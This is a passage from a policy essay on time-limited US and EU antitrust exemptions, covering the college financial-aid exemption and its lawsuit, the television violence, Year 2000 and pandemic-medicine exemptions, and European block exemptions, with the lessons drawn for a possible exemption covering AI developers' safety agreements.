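The House Judiciary Committee held no hearings on the 1997, 2008 and 2015 bills. In 1997 it explained that the bill only extended existing law and that the committee knew of no complaints. But the colleges had only recently adopted common principles, so few people could have had reason to complain by then.

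The House voted 400 to 0 in 2001 to make the exemption permanent, but the Senate restored a time limit, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Need-Based Educational Aid Act of 2007* (2008). In 2008, the House again voted for a permanent exemption and the Senate again restored a time limit. The president signed that year's extension on the day the exemption was due to expire. The official title of the *Need-Based Educational Aid Act of 2008* (2008) still describes it as a law "to make permanent" the favorable treatment of student aid, although its text only replaces "2008" with "2015."

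The disagreement in 2001 caused a lapse of about seven weeks. The Senate passed its version three days after the exemption expired, and the president did not sign the law until November 20. The *Need-Based Educational Aid Act of 2001* (2001) expressly made the renewal retroactive to September 30. The later extensions of the cybersecurity law had no such provision, so readers have to infer whether they were retroactive.

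The 2015 renewal was the only one that narrowed the exemption. It removed permission for the data exchange, which colleges had not used, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Need-Based Educational Aid Act of 2015* (2015). GAO had found that three colleges tried the exchange and gave up because it was too much work for little useful information. This was a modest result for a deadline, since nobody wanted the permission, but Congress also resisted pressure to widen the exemption. NAICU's *Anti-Trust* says that the association of private colleges recommended in 2013 that Congress exempt all private, nonprofit institutions.

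### The 2006 study

The 2001 law required the only serious review in the exemption's history. It ordered GAO to report by September 2006, two years before the exemption was next due to expire, and required the colleges to keep student records for the study.

By then 28 selective colleges had formed the 568 Presidents' Group, named after the section. Their main project was a shared formula, the *consensus approach*, for calculating a family's expected contribution. A college subtracts that contribution from the cost of attendance to find the student's need. The group's formula was often more generous than the standard one, partly because it limited how much of a home's value counted as wealth. GAO gave the example of a Maryland family with $120,000 in income and $350,000 in home equity. The limit reduced the family's expected contribution from $58,243 to $42,449. At a college costing $50,000,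 the student's need would rise from zero to about $7,600.

To measure the formula's effects, GAO compared seven members with seven similar colleges outside the group. The members were Cornell, Duke, Georgetown, Notre Dame, Vanderbilt, Wake Forest and Yale. The others were Brandeis, Bryn Mawr, New York University, Princeton, Tulane, the University of Rochester and Washington University in St. Louis. GAO used federal survey data on first-year students from 1995–96, before the formula existed, and from 2003–04, soon after members began to use it. It then subtracted the change at the outside colleges from the change at the members to remove trends common to both groups.

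GAO found no statistically significant effect on what students paid or on who enrolled. Need-based grants at member colleges rose by about $6,100 more per student than at colleges outside the group, but total grants did not change significantly, probably because members cut other scholarships. Low-income students received about $12,100 more in total aid, though much of the increase was probably in loans or paid work.

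GAO also looked at 79 students who got into several member colleges and several others. The members expected these students' families to pay $27,166 on average, and the other colleges expected $27,395. Within each group of colleges, the amount for a typical student varied by about $6,000. So the formula had not given students the consistent bills its supporters had promised. One likely reason is that 12 of the 25 colleges using it had adopted only parts of it.

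These results were too imprecise to show that the exemption did no harm. GAO estimated that the formula raised the price students paid by $3,021, but the sample was too small to distinguish that figure from zero. The later data also came from a single year, when some members had barely started to use the formula, and GAO warned that it might be too soon to judge. GAO's comparison could also have missed part of any price increase. If an agreement among Cornell, Duke and Yale reduced competition for students, Princeton could have offered smaller grants too, and prices would have risen at both sets of colleges.

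Congress made little use of the study. The House committee's 2008 report mentioned it without discussing its findings. In 2015 the committee cited it as showing that the exemption had not made college less affordable. In the House debate that year (*Need-Based Educational Aid Act of 2015*, Congressional Record, 2015), the bill's sponsor, Lamar Smith, said that GAO had found no abuse of the exemption. GAO had not looked for any, and stated in its report that it did not address whether the colleges might be breaking antitrust law. Congress never ordered a second study, and the colleges' duty to keep records ended with the first study.

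To join the group, a college signed a certificate that its admissions were need-blind. The whole exemption depended on that condition, but GAO's study described no outside check on it, and this weakness later became important. An exemption for AI developers that covered only agreements made for safety would have the same weakness if developers certified their own motives.

### What the students alleged

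On January 9, 2022, former students filed a class action, Henry v. Brown University, which eventually named seventeen universities. Judge Matthew Kennelly described their claims in a September 2025 opinion, which the plaintiffs in a separate case, Team Schierl Companies v. Aspirus (2025), attached to their *Notice of Supplemental Authority*. The students allege that members agreed to make need the main basis for aid, calculate it with the group's formula, follow shared guidelines for adjusting the results, and exchange information about their calculations each year. They contend that this was a price-fixing cartel that reduced grants and so raised the price of college.

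The exemption seemed to allow much of this, so the students also had to show that it did not apply. Their first complaint accused nine of the universities of favoring wealthy applicants, for example by giving an advantage to the children of donors or by considering ability to pay when admitting students from a waiting list. The students argued that the other universities lost their protection by cooperating with those nine.

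Brown argued that it had not violated the exemption's conditions if another member, without Brown's knowledge, was not need-blind. The Justice Department disagreed in a statement to the court in July 2022, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Financial aid antitrust lawsuit can move ahead, judge says* (2022). The department also argued that admissions had to be need-blind for every student, including transfer students and those admitted from a waiting list. In August, Kennelly refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that, whichever definition of "need-blind" he used, the students had plausibly alleged that the universities did not admit everyone on that basis.

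The universities maintain that their conduct was lawful and helped students. The 568 Presidents' Group told Congress in 2015 that the exemption directed money to students with the greatest need and reduced their debts. GAO's study partly supports this defense. Many colleges that adopted only part of the formula told GAO that adopting all of it would cost too much, which suggests that the formula was not a way to save money on aid. The law also barred members from agreeing on individual awards, and the House committee noted in 2015 that they made competing offers to the same student.

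This evidence does not settle the dispute, because a formula can be more generous than the standard one and still leave students with less aid than they would have received under open competition. Hal Singer, an economist working for the students, tried to measure the difference by comparing each university's aid in the years when it belonged to the group with its aid in other years. He found that membership reduced aid. The comparison is useful because several universities joined or left at different times, and it covers many more years than GAO's. The universities object that the results swing inexplicably from year to year and that Singer counted some students who paid no tuition as overcharged, according to Yona, in *Five Remaining Elite Universities Granted Appeal of Class Certification*. In 2025, Kennelly rejected their challenge to a central part of the method, but he ruled only on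 whether a jury could hear the evidence.

### Why the exemption ended

Congress did not have to vote to end the exemption, so there is no roll call or committee report to explain why it expired. The lawsuit is the most likely reason. By September 2022, the Justice Department had sided with the students on a key question and a federal judge had let the case proceed. A legislator who sponsored a renewal would have had to ask colleagues to protect universities accused of price fixing, and the universities would have had to defend their admissions practices in public while preparing for trial.

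The exemption had also lost its main champion when Smith, who had worked on every renewal since 1997, left Congress in January 2019. The group had shrunk too, from 28 members in 2006 to 23 in 2015. Congress had renewed the exemption four times without opposition, and the lawsuit was the most obvious change since 2015. But the lawsuit alone may not have stopped the renewal, because Congress might have neglected a small exemption in an election year anyway.

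The group disbanded that fall. The students' lawyers give November 4, 2022, as the last day of membership, five weeks after the exemption expired. Without the exemption, a court would probably have judged a shared formula under the rule of reason, as the appeals court had required in MIT's case. But the members would have had to make that argument while they were already being sued.

Section 568 had no savings clause, but the universities could still rely on the exemption for their earlier conduct. In January 2026, Kennelly treated it as a possible defense and left a jury to decide whether it applied, according to LCW's *Court Allows Claims Challenging Universities' Coordinated Financial Aid Methodology to Move Forward* (2026). The statute's wording probably helped, because it made the agreements themselves lawful. The proposed class also includes students who enrolled in the fall of 2022,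 whose colleges had mostly set their aid before the exemption expired but billed them for a spring term afterward. A savings clause could have clarified whether the exemption covered those bills.

### The settlements and the delayed trial

Twelve universities have settled for a total of about $319 million, Cities 92.9 reports. The University of Chicago was first, in August 2023, for $13.5 million. Emory and Yale then agreed to pay $18.5 million each, Brown $19.5 million, and Columbia and Duke $24 million each. The next four agreed to pay more, with Dartmouth and Rice at $33.75 million each, Northwestern at $43.5 million and Vanderbilt at $55 million. The last two to settle, Caltech for $16.75 million and Johns Hopkins for $18.5 million, had joined the group only in its final years. Brown admitted no wrongdoing, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown settles antitrust admissions lawsuit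 for $19.5 million* (2024), and a settlement often reflects the cost and risk of a trial as much as the strength of the claim.

Former students began to receive payments in August 2026, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Payments Go Out in Financial Aid Price-Fixing Suit* (2026). Kennelly's *Order on Motion for Class Certification* (2026) puts the fund at $220 million after fees and the number of claims at more than 74,000, an average of just under $3,000 per claim.

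Cornell, Georgetown, MIT, Notre Dame and the University of Pennsylvania have not settled. Kennelly allowed the case against them to proceed as a class action on June 1, 2026, after the students' lawyers caused a delay. One firm had misled the court about its arrangement with a company that funded the lawsuit, and two others had gone along with it. Kennelly required new lead counsel but found that the conduct had not harmed the students. He considered a settlement with these five universities unlikely because they were unwilling to pay anything close to what the others had paid.

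On August 24, 2026, a federal appeals court agreed to review the class ruling, but only on whether Kennelly adequately examined the expert evidence that the agreement affected the whole class. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Litigation drags on in $2 billion price-fixing lawsuit against Penn* (2026) reported that the trial was due to start in early November. Kennelly postponed it while the appeal proceeds, according to Law360's *Ill. Aid-Fixing Trial Delayed As 7th Circ. Review Proceeds*. If the appeal fails, the five universities will face a class of more than 200,000 people and, by Yona's account, at least $1.7 billion in damages.

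The claims reach back to students who enrolled in 2003, despite the usual four-year limit. Judge Kennelly left it to a jury to decide when the students could reasonably have discovered their injury. A university that believed for two decades that it was exempt could therefore owe damages for much of that time.

### What the deadline did and what the lawsuit did

In thirty years, the deadlines produced one real study and one minor amendment. They did not lead Congress to ask whether the colleges met the need-blind condition, which is the first thing a review should have checked. The students' lawyers investigated that question because they stood to earn a large fee, and they could obtain the colleges' internal records through the courts. On this evidence, private litigation exposed possible abuse much better than reauthorization did.

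The lawsuit alone did not end the cooperation, however. The group continued for almost nine months after the students sued, then broke up within five weeks of the expiry. It had survived a longer lapse in 2001, probably because the colleges expected Congress to restore the exemption and no one was suing them. The expiry and the lawsuit together seem to have ended the cooperation, though the only evidence is the timing. Kennelly's refusal to dismiss the case came so soon before the deadline that the group might have disbanded even if Congress had renewed the exemption.

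There is little sign that the expiry date discouraged colleges from cooperating. According to the membership periods in the lawsuit, Yale returned in about 2018, Caltech joined by 2020 and Johns Hopkins joined by 2022, when the exemption had only months left. But colleges could leave the group at any time, as Chicago did in 2014, and had no expensive joint facility to pay for, so their decisions, like those of the sealift carriers, are weak evidence about longer commitments. The greatest legal insecurity for these universities came from the need-blind condition, under which they could lose their protection at any time, including for past years.

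If the House had prevailed in 2001, the exemption would have become permanent. The students could still have sued, because they claim that the universities broke its conditions. But colleges that did admit every student on a need-blind basis could have formed a new group under the same protection. That would have helped students only if the formula lowered what they paid. Now that the group has ended, researchers can test this more easily by comparing how grants changed after 2022 at former members and at similar colleges that never joined.

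## Exemptions for television violence, the Year 2000 bug and pandemic medicines

The college exemption protected a practice that the colleges hoped to continue indefinitely. AI developers are asking for something closer to the exemptions that let rivals work together for a limited time against one stated danger. Congress gave one to the television industry in 1990, so that companies could agree on how to handle violent programs, and another in 1998 to companies preparing their computers for the year 2000. Both ended on the dates in their original texts. A 2006 exemption for companies developing vaccines and drugs against pandemics was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it nine times.

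### Television violence

For about thirty years the National Association of Broadcasters ran a television code with rules on violence and advertising. The Justice Department challenged some of the advertising rules, and in 1982 a federal judge held that one of them, a ban on advertising two or more products in a commercial shorter than sixty seconds, was illegal per se. In the department's view, the ban raised the price of airtime. After the ruling, the association dropped the whole code, including the rules on violence, which the case had not touched. When Senator Paul Simon of Illinois later urged the networks to reduce violence together, they replied that antitrust law prevented this. Simon set out to remove that obstacle, whether it was their real reason or only an excuse.

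The Television Program Improvement Act became law on December 1, 1990. It allowed people in the television industry to discuss and agree on voluntary guidelines to reduce the harm from on-screen violence, but it did not protect boycotts. The text in Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017) limits the exemption to joint action during "the 3-year period beginning on December 1, 1990." Because protection depends on the date of the conduct, this wording has the same effect as a savings clause. In 1995, the networks could still have used the exemption to defend a meeting held in 1992, but not one held in 1994.

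The industry used most of the three years before it agreed on anything.

| Date | What happened | Months after the exemption began |
|---|---|---|
| December 1992 | ABC, CBS and NBC published joint standards on violence | 24 |
| June 1993 | The independent stations' association adopted guidelines and viewer warnings | 30 |
| June 30, 1993 | The three networks and Fox agreed to broadcast warnings to parents | 31 |
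| December 1, 1993 | The exemption expired | 36 |
| February 1994 | The networks and the cable industry agreed to pay for independent monitors | 38 |
| December 1996 | The industry announced a rating system for programs | 72 |

Under the networks' standards, violence should serve the plot or the characters and not look glamorous. The independent stations' similar guidelines discouraged gore and scenes that viewers might imitate, recommended special care with children's programs, and suggested wording for warnings. Neither document limited the number of violent scenes or set penalties for broadcasters who ignored it.

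Critics thought these measures were weak. The networks' standards closely resembled the internal rules each network already had, and each network would decide for itself what counted as gratuitous violence. Representative Edward Markey wanted television sets to include a device that let parents block violent programs, since warnings don't protect children when their parents are out of the room. Simon welcomed the standards but pressed for outside monitoring to show whether anything had changed. In October 1993, six weeks before the exemption expired, Attorney General Janet Reno told a Senate committee that Congress could constitutionally regulate television violence and should do so if the industry failed to act.

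The monitoring came too late to measure the standards' effect. A large university study paid for by the cable industry found violence in about 60 percent of programs in each of three seasons from 1994 to 1997, with no downward trend. But it had no comparable figures from before 1992. Violence might have fallen when the standards appeared and then leveled off, or the standards might have changed nothing.

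Pressure from Congress seems to explain the timing of the agreements in the table better than the exemption's deadline does. Nothing of note emerged in the first two years, and then three agreements appeared in seven months, which is consistent with the deadline hurrying the industry along. But pressure from Congress was growing over the same period, and the industry had more to fear from a law on violence than from the end of an exemption. If the deadline had been the main force, cooperation should have stopped or slowed once it passed. Instead, the industry agreed on monitors two months after the exemption expired, and the rating system followed a 1996 law that required new television sets to include Markey's blocking device.

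### What the broadcasters did after the exemption expired

The independent stations did worry about the expiry. On November 18, 1993, thirteen days before it, the Association of Independent Television Stations (1993) wrote to ask the Justice Department whether stations could keep discussing violence with one another and with their program suppliers, produce antiviolence messages, and collect data on how stations chose, scheduled and edited programs.

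The Department of Justice replied on January 25, 1994, in its *Response To The Association Of Independent Television Stations, Inc.'s Request* (1994), that it did not intend to challenge the proposed work or the measures the stations had already taken. It compared the guidelines to ordinary industry standards, which courts judge under the rule of reason, and found them unlikely to harm competition. It also distinguished them from the advertising rule that had lost in court in 1982, because they were not designed to raise prices.

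So the department believed the exemption had covered conduct that was probably legal anyway. The networks' stated reason for not acting in the 1980s was therefore weak, though they could not have been sure of that in 1985, three years after the ruling on the old code. The exemption may have been most useful because it removed that reason.

In the letter, the department also counted safety as a benefit to competition, which the Supreme Court had refused to do for the engineers in 1978. It reasoned that parents who do not know how violent a program is may switch the television off, so reliable warnings could increase the audience. Reasonable safety standards likewise raise demand for a product by reducing the risk to consumers. AI developers could use this argument to defend shared testing. It would help them less with a binding promise to hold back a model, because the department repeatedly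 relied on each station remaining free to make its own decisions.

The independent stations had neither an exemption nor a letter for almost eight weeks between the expiry and the reply. The letter covered only those stations, so the four big networks had to judge their own position from its reasoning. It also did not bind private plaintiffs. None of this seems to have led to a lawsuit.

Some members of Congress wanted to restore the exemption. The Television Improvement Act of 1997, a House bill with a Senate counterpart, would have exempted agreements on voluntary guidelines for "telecast material," a broader subject than violence. It did not pass. In 1999, after the Columbine High School shootings, the Senate added an exemption for guidelines on violent entertainment to a juvenile crime bill, but the House and Senate never agreed on a final text. The case for an exemption was weaker than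 in 1990 because broadcasters had since shown that they could cooperate without one.

### A danger with a date

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits. A program that read "00" as 1900 might calculate that a loan was a century overdue or reject a credit card as expired. Nobody could be sure how many systems had the fault. A company that repaired its own systems could still fail if its bank, supplier or power company had not repaired theirs.

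Companies therefore needed information from one another, but lawyers were reluctant to let them share it, because a company that said its product was ready might be sued if the product wasn't. The law firm Thelen Reid described businesses that had long struggled to get answers from vendors and partners. The Senate bill that led to the law stated that companies needed to exchange information "without undue concern about litigation," and Congress made the free exchange of readiness information one of the law's purposes.

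President Clinton signed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act on October 19, 1998. Most of it limited lawsuits over what companies said about their readiness. A separate section exempted conduct from antitrust law if its sole purpose was to correct or avoid a Year 2000 computer failure or to pass on information that would help others do so. According to FindLaw, the exemption applied to conduct and agreements after October 19, 1998, and before July 14, 2001. Boycotts, price fixing, market division and agreements on output remained illegal.

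The Year 2000 exemption lasted less than three years, from about fourteen months before January 1, 2000, to about eighteen months after it. It ended three years to the day after Clinton announced the proposal. This left time to deal with errors that would surface later, for instance on February 29, 2000, which some programs did not recognize as a date, or when companies closed their accounts for the first full year of the new century.

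A fixed expiry suits problems like the Year 2000 bug. When they wrote the exemption, legislators could estimate how long it would be useful, so they did not have to guess how long to wait before a review. Joint testing in 2003 would have been of little use, so companies had no reason to sign agreements that would outlast the exemption. The expiry date therefore discouraged almost no long-term investment, which is the usual drawback of such dates. Companies also had to act quickly regardless of the statute, because a bank that put off testing until 2000 would have been too late.

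Some programmers dealt with the Year 2000 bug without rewriting their software to store four-digit years. They told the computer to read low two-digit numbers as years in the 2000s and high ones as years in the 1900s, and a few of these repairs failed when the calendar passed the chosen cutoff in 2020. The companies affected did not need an antitrust exemption to fix them. A separate 1999 law on lawsuits over actual failures covered those that happened before the end of 2002, so Congress evidently thought that harm from the bug could outlast the need for companies to cooperate on fixing it.

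### Did companies use the Year 2000 exemption?

Companies' use of the act's protection for statements is well documented, because they had to label a document to claim the strongest form of that protection. The phrase "Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure" soon appeared on corporate websites and in letters to customers. FindLaw's *Year 2000* explains that a company could also cover a statement made as early as January 1996 if it notified the recipients within forty-five days of the act's passage.

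The antitrust exemption required no label, notice or report, and there is little record of companies relying on it. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the federal effort, credited the act in its final report with encouraging companies to share information. This is weak evidence that the antitrust section helped, because the council belonged to the administration that had proposed the act and was praising the act as a whole.

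Rivals were also cooperating before the exemption existed. Electric utilities began pooling test results through a research institute in 1997. In mid-1998 the Justice Department told the securities industry's trade association that it would not challenge a plan to exchange information about the readiness of vendors' products. The exemption probably reassured smaller companies whose lawyers had not followed these developments, but it seems unlikely that many large projects depended on it.

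The exemption ended on July 14, 2001, and nobody made a serious attempt to renew it. Representatives Tom Davis and Jim Moran had already proposed similar protection, modeled on the Year 2000 act, for companies that shared information about cyberattacks. In 2002 Congress passed a version that kept such information out of public records but omitted the antitrust exemption, which companies did not get until the cybersecurity law of 2015. Congress made the case for the new purpose separately instead of stretching the old exemption to cover it. Adler and Walker, who worry that old powers come to be applied to problems their drafters never considered, could cite this as a success for a fixed term.

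### Pandemic medicines

A drug company has little commercial reason to make a vaccine against a disease that may never spread. If several companies do try, they may all work on the same approach or compete for the same scarce ingredients. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, signed on December 19, 2006, includes an antitrust exemption that lets them divide the work under government supervision. The exemption covers the development, manufacture, distribution, purchase and storage of *countermeasures*, the law's term for products such as vaccines, drugs and tests that protect the public from an epidemic or a biological attack.

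The exemption protects meetings and agreements separately. The U.S. Code's *Collaboration and coordination* allows the secretary of health and human services to call companies together after notifying the attorney general, the FTC and the secretary of homeland security. The health secretary leads the meeting, keeps a verbatim transcript and limits discussion to the permitted subjects. Companies do not violate antitrust law by taking part, but this protection does not cover agreements they make there.

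For a written agreement to be exempt, the health secretary must send it to the attorney general and the FTC and explain why the companies need to cooperate. The attorney general has fifteen business days to decide, or twenty-five with an extension. An agreement qualifies only if it has no substantial anticompetitive effect beyond what is reasonably necessary to make the product available. The attorney general can approve limits on production and even a division of markets, which would normally be illegal per se, but cannot approve an agreement on prices.

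Each approval of a pandemic agreement lasts three years, after which the attorney general must renew it unless there is a reason to refuse. Under the Defense Production Act, by contrast, an agreement ends after five years unless officials repeat their findings. A busy or indifferent official would therefore leave a pandemic agreement in force but let a defense agreement expire.

The law also required the attorney general and the FTC to report to Congress on how companies used the exemption, first within a year and "biannually thereafter." Strictly, that means twice a year, although PolicyRisk summarizes it as every two years. Under either reading, Congress would have received several reports before each of the first renewals.

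### Nine extensions

The exemption originally lasted six years. The dates below come from the code's amendment notes and, for the latest extensions, from PolicyRisk's copy.

| Extension became law | New expiry date | Gap since the previous expiry |
|---|---|---|
| March 13, 2013 | December 2018 | Twelve weeks, covered retroactively |
| June 24, 2019 | December 2023 | Six months |
| November 17, 2023 | January 19, 2024 | None |
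| January 19, 2024 | March 8, 2024 | None |
| March 9, 2024 | December 31, 2024 | Part of a day |
| December 21, 2024 | March 31, 2025 | None |
| March 15, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | None |
| November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 | Six weeks |
| February 3, 2026 | December 31, 2026 | A few days |

Apart from technical corrections in 2019, every extension changed only the date. According to Legilist, a bill in the 2011–2012 Congress would have extended just the exemption for one year. Congress instead waited to renew the whole preparedness law and missed the deadline. It closed the gap by making the 2013 extension take effect as if enacted on December 17, 2012, two days before the six years ran out.

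Later extensions have no such provision. In the law that ended the 2025 shutdown, Congress expressly backdated the extensions for farm and veterans' programs to September 30, but not the extension of the pandemic exemption. A plaintiff could argue that Congress knew how to cover the gap and chose not to. A company could reply, as it could under the cybersecurity law, that the amended text reads as if the protection had never stopped. The question may never matter for the pandemic exemption.

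Since 2023, renewal of the exemption has depended on disputes about other subjects. A Senate committee easily approved a renewal of the preparedness law that year, but Axios' *The expiring programs Congress needs to address* (2024) reported that House Republicans and Democrats were divided over whether to use the bill to expand the Food and Drug Administration's powers over drug shortages. In the meantime, Congress extended the antitrust exemption and a few other provisions through stopgap bills. In December 2024 negotiators included a longer renewal in a year-end spending package, but Republican leaders dropped it along with most of the package after Elon Musk and Donald Trump attacked the bill.

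On November 24, 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Neal Dunn introduced a bill to renew the preparedness law. Trahan's office said in *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) that the expiry of the law's core powers in 2023 created uncertainty for health agencies and private companies. The announcement discusses hospitals, the national stockpile and congressional oversight, but not antitrust.

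The short extensions have made the three-year approvals unreliable. If two vaccine makers received approval for a joint factory in November 2026, it would nominally last until November 2029. But the section that gives the approval legal force expires on December 31, 2026, and has no clause protecting existing approvals. The companies might argue that an approval already granted keeps its full term, but they would be unwise to rely on that argument when deciding to build a factory. The permanent defense in the Defense Production Act avoids this problem.

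### An emergency in which companies chose other routes

The exemption should have been most useful during the COVID-19 pandemic. It was in force from June 2019 until after the federal health emergency ended in May 2023, and it covered the products the country needed. In March 2020 the Department of Justice and the FTC offered, in their *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19*, to help the health department use the preparedness law "as appropriate."

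Medical distributors relied instead on a letter from the Justice Department and later on the FEMA agreement. In July 2020 the department wrote a similar letter to six companies, including Eli Lilly, AstraZeneca and Amgen, that wanted to exchange information about factories able to make antibody treatments. Their plan closely fit the 2006 exemption, which, unlike the letter, would have protected them from private lawsuits. But the department had promised to answer such requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information, while the exemption required a meeting called by the health secretary, a written agreement and then up to five weeks of review. Vaccine makers mostly worked under separate contracts with the government and had less need to agree with one another.

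There is very little public evidence that anyone has ever used the exemption. Even specialists seem to have overlooked it. In the spring of 2020, the American Antitrust Institute's *Designing an Effective Pandemic Response That Minimizes Lasting Harm to Competition* argued that companies should get immunity for pandemic work only through the Defense Production Act, which it described as designed for such a scenario. It did not discuss the law that Congress had written specifically for pandemics.

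The institute, which favors strong antitrust enforcement, objected to the letters because the distributors had promised to cooperate only for as long as the public needed it. It thought this promise too vague to have legal force and wanted companies to name a date by which they would either stop or ask for another review. Legislators had set a deadline for the exemption, but companies apparently did not use that exemption, and the cooperation that took place had no end date.

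### What Congress could ask about an unused exemption

Reviewers normally consider whether the exemption helped and whether anyone abused it. If companies have hardly used it, reviewers have little evidence on either question. Legislators may then extend the exemption because it has done no harm, or end it because it has done no good. Neither reason is sound, because a lack of use does not show whether the exemption will be needed in a future emergency.

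Congress could find out more by asking about the occasions when companies might have used the exemption and did not. In 2023 it had an excellent one. It could have asked the antibody makers why they preferred a letter, and the health department whether it had considered calling a meeting under the 2006 law. Each possible answer points to a different remedy:

- If the procedure was too slow, Congress could allow temporary approval while the attorney general completes the review.
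- If officials and companies did not know about it, the health department could include it in its emergency exercises.
- If ordinary antitrust law already allowed the cooperation, Congress could let the exemption expire at little cost.
- If companies feared that the exemption would end before their project did, the expiry date was part of the problem.

The required reports were the natural place for this inquiry. The FTC lists monitoring and reporting among its duties under the law, and a finding that companies had made no requests during the worst pandemic in a century would have been important. The text of the law has not changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions* (2026) notes that Congress trades frequent review against stability when it chooses how long a provision will last. Congress has recently voted often on this exemption, but the votes have involved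 little review and have not provided stability.

A fixed date is a poor trigger for reviewing an emergency power that may go unused for a decade. Reviewers in 2012 or 2018 could have learned almost nothing, because companies had not yet faced an emergency of the size the law was meant for. A requirement to report within a year of the end of a declared emergency would have produced a review when there was something to examine.

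### What each deadline achieved

| Exemption | Did the deadline bring agreement sooner? | Did it end the exemption on time? |
|---|---|---|
| Television violence, 1990 | Possibly, though the threat of new laws was probably stronger | Yes |
| Year 2000 fault, 1998 | No, since the calendar already did so | Yes |
| Pandemic medicines, 2006 | No, as far as the public record shows | No |

The television violence exemption expired on time in December 1993 even though television violence had not ended, so a deadline can work for a problem that persists. Neither the television exemption nor the Year 2000 exemption belonged to a larger program that needed regular renewal. To extend either one, its supporters would have had to persuade Congress to act on that subject alone. The pandemic exemption came up for renewal with hospital grants, disaster staff and other provisions that few legislators wanted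 to lose, so Congress could extend it without anyone having to defend it.

The college exemption is a reason not to read too much into this, because Congress renewed it four times through separate laws. A small group of colleges used it constantly, and a sponsor looked after it. By contrast, the broadcasters no longer needed their exemption by 1993, and nobody needed the one for the Year 2000 fault by 2001. An exemption for AI developers would probably have attentive users, and if Congress passed it as part of the annual defense bill, later defense bills could renew it each time.

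## Time limits renewed by regulators: European block exemptions and the Delta–Aeromexico alliance

Congress decided whether to renew most of the exemptions described so far, but in the European Union and in American aviation a regulator decides and, unlike Congress, has to give reasons. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition law, has renewed, rewritten and ended exemptions this way for decades. The US Department of Transportation, which has used this method less often, exempted an alliance between Delta Air Lines and Aeromexico from antitrust law for five years in 2016. The alliance still had its immunity in August 2026. The department had never ruled on the application to renew it, and a court had just overturned the department's attempt to end it.

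### How the Commission makes a block exemption

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, but exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, and consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. It must also restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in the market. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify. If they are wrong, the Commission can fine them up to 10 percent of their worldwide annual revenue, and injured customers can sue in national courts for their actual losses, but not for triple damages.

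A block exemption removes this uncertainty for a whole category of agreements. It is a regulation that sets criteria, usually a ceiling on the partners' combined market share and a list of forbidden terms. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Commission Updates Antitrust Framework for Technology Transfer Agreements*, an agreement that meets the criteria is exempt automatically, so companies don't have to apply. National courts must respect the exemption, so it also protects companies against private plaintiffs. If an agreement turns out to harm competition, the Commission or a national authority can withdraw that agreement's protection from then on.

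When a block exemption expires, the companies it covered must again judge their agreements against the four conditions. They lose certainty, but their legal risk rises less than it might for American companies that lose an exemption, because EU law has no equivalent of per se illegality. Even a serious restriction can in theory meet the conditions.

Starting in 1965, EU governments passed a series of laws that let the Commission issue these exemptions but require each one to have a limited term. The requirement makes sense because a block exemption rests on a prediction that nearly all agreements of a certain kind will meet the four conditions, and market changes can make that prediction wrong. For most kinds of agreement, the Commission may also amend or repeal an exemption early if the facts behind it change, but it must then give companies time to adapt their existing agreements.

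Work on a replacement starts years before the expiry date. Officials first evaluate how the exemption has worked, using a public call for evidence, questionnaires and often an outside study, and publish their findings. The Commission then decides whether to extend the exemption, revise it or let it expire. To revise it, the Commission publishes a draft, gives the public at least a month to comment, and consults the national competition authorities. It then adopts the final text without a vote in the European Parliament.

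| Exemption | Last completed term | What the Commission did at the end | Extra time for existing agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping consortia | April 2020 to April 25, 2024 | Let it expire | None |
| Technology transfer | May 1, 2014 to April 30, 2026 | Replaced it the next day | One year, to April 30, 2027 |
| Research and development | January 1, 2011 to June 30, 2023 | Replaced it the next day, until June 30, 2035 | Two years, to June 30, 2025 |

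### The end of the shipping exemption

Container lines often carry one another's cargo so that together they can offer a weekly service that none could fill alone. The Commission first exempted these arrangements, called consortia, in 1995. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, it reasoned that consortia use the space on ships better and can pass on a fair share of the savings to customers. Container Management's *European Commission decides not to extend antitrust block exemption* (2023) reported that the exemption covered groups with less than 30 percent of the market. It did not allow them to fix prices.

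The Commission renewed the exemption in 2000 and 2005. It adopted a new version in 2009 and extended that in 2014 and 2020, according to Daily Cargo News. Many freight customers opposed the 2020 extension. The Commission answered that the lines' costs and their customers' prices had both fallen by about 30 percent per container in recent years, and that service quality had remained stable. But it extended the exemption for four years instead of the usual five. Then the pandemic disrupted ports and pushed freight rates to several times their earlier level, and customers renewed their complaints.

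In August 2022, twenty months before the expiry date, the Commission called for evidence on how the exemption had performed since 2020 (EUbusiness). It consulted shipping lines, customers and other regulators, and used an independent study, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not extend block exemption regulation for liner shipping consortia*. On October 10, 2023, it announced that it would let the exemption expire.

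EU Law Live's *Commission will not extend the Block Exemption Regulation for shipping consortia* reported the staff evaluation's findings that few consortia qualified for the exemption, that it saved them little in legal costs, and that it played only a secondary role in their decisions to cooperate. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that a few dominant lines and their alliances had also gained market share, and that fewer of the small and medium-sized lines that had benefited most from the exemption remained. Those lines found it harder to use the exemption to offer an alternative to their larger rivals. Didier Reynders, the commissioner responsible, called the exemption "no longer adapted to those new market conditions," according to Shipping Telegraph.

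These reasons concern the exemption's usefulness, so the Commission did not have to decide whether consortia had caused high shipping prices during the pandemic. Meanwhile, Congress was extending its exemption for pandemic medicines without any such review. The Commission had already let an exemption for insurers' shared risk statistics expire in 2017, because insurers could cooperate under the general rules.

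The shipping lines' subsequent decisions support the finding that the exemption mattered little to them. In January 2024, three months before the exemption expired, Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd announced a new long-term partnership to begin in 2025. The next month, the four lines in the Ocean Alliance extended their cooperation to 2032. But these lines are among the largest in the world, with large legal departments, and on some routes they were probably too big to qualify for the exemption. The effect on small lines would be more informative. Small lines can still use a general exemption for companies that divide or share production, but its market share ceiling is 20 percent, compared with 30 percent under the expired exemption.

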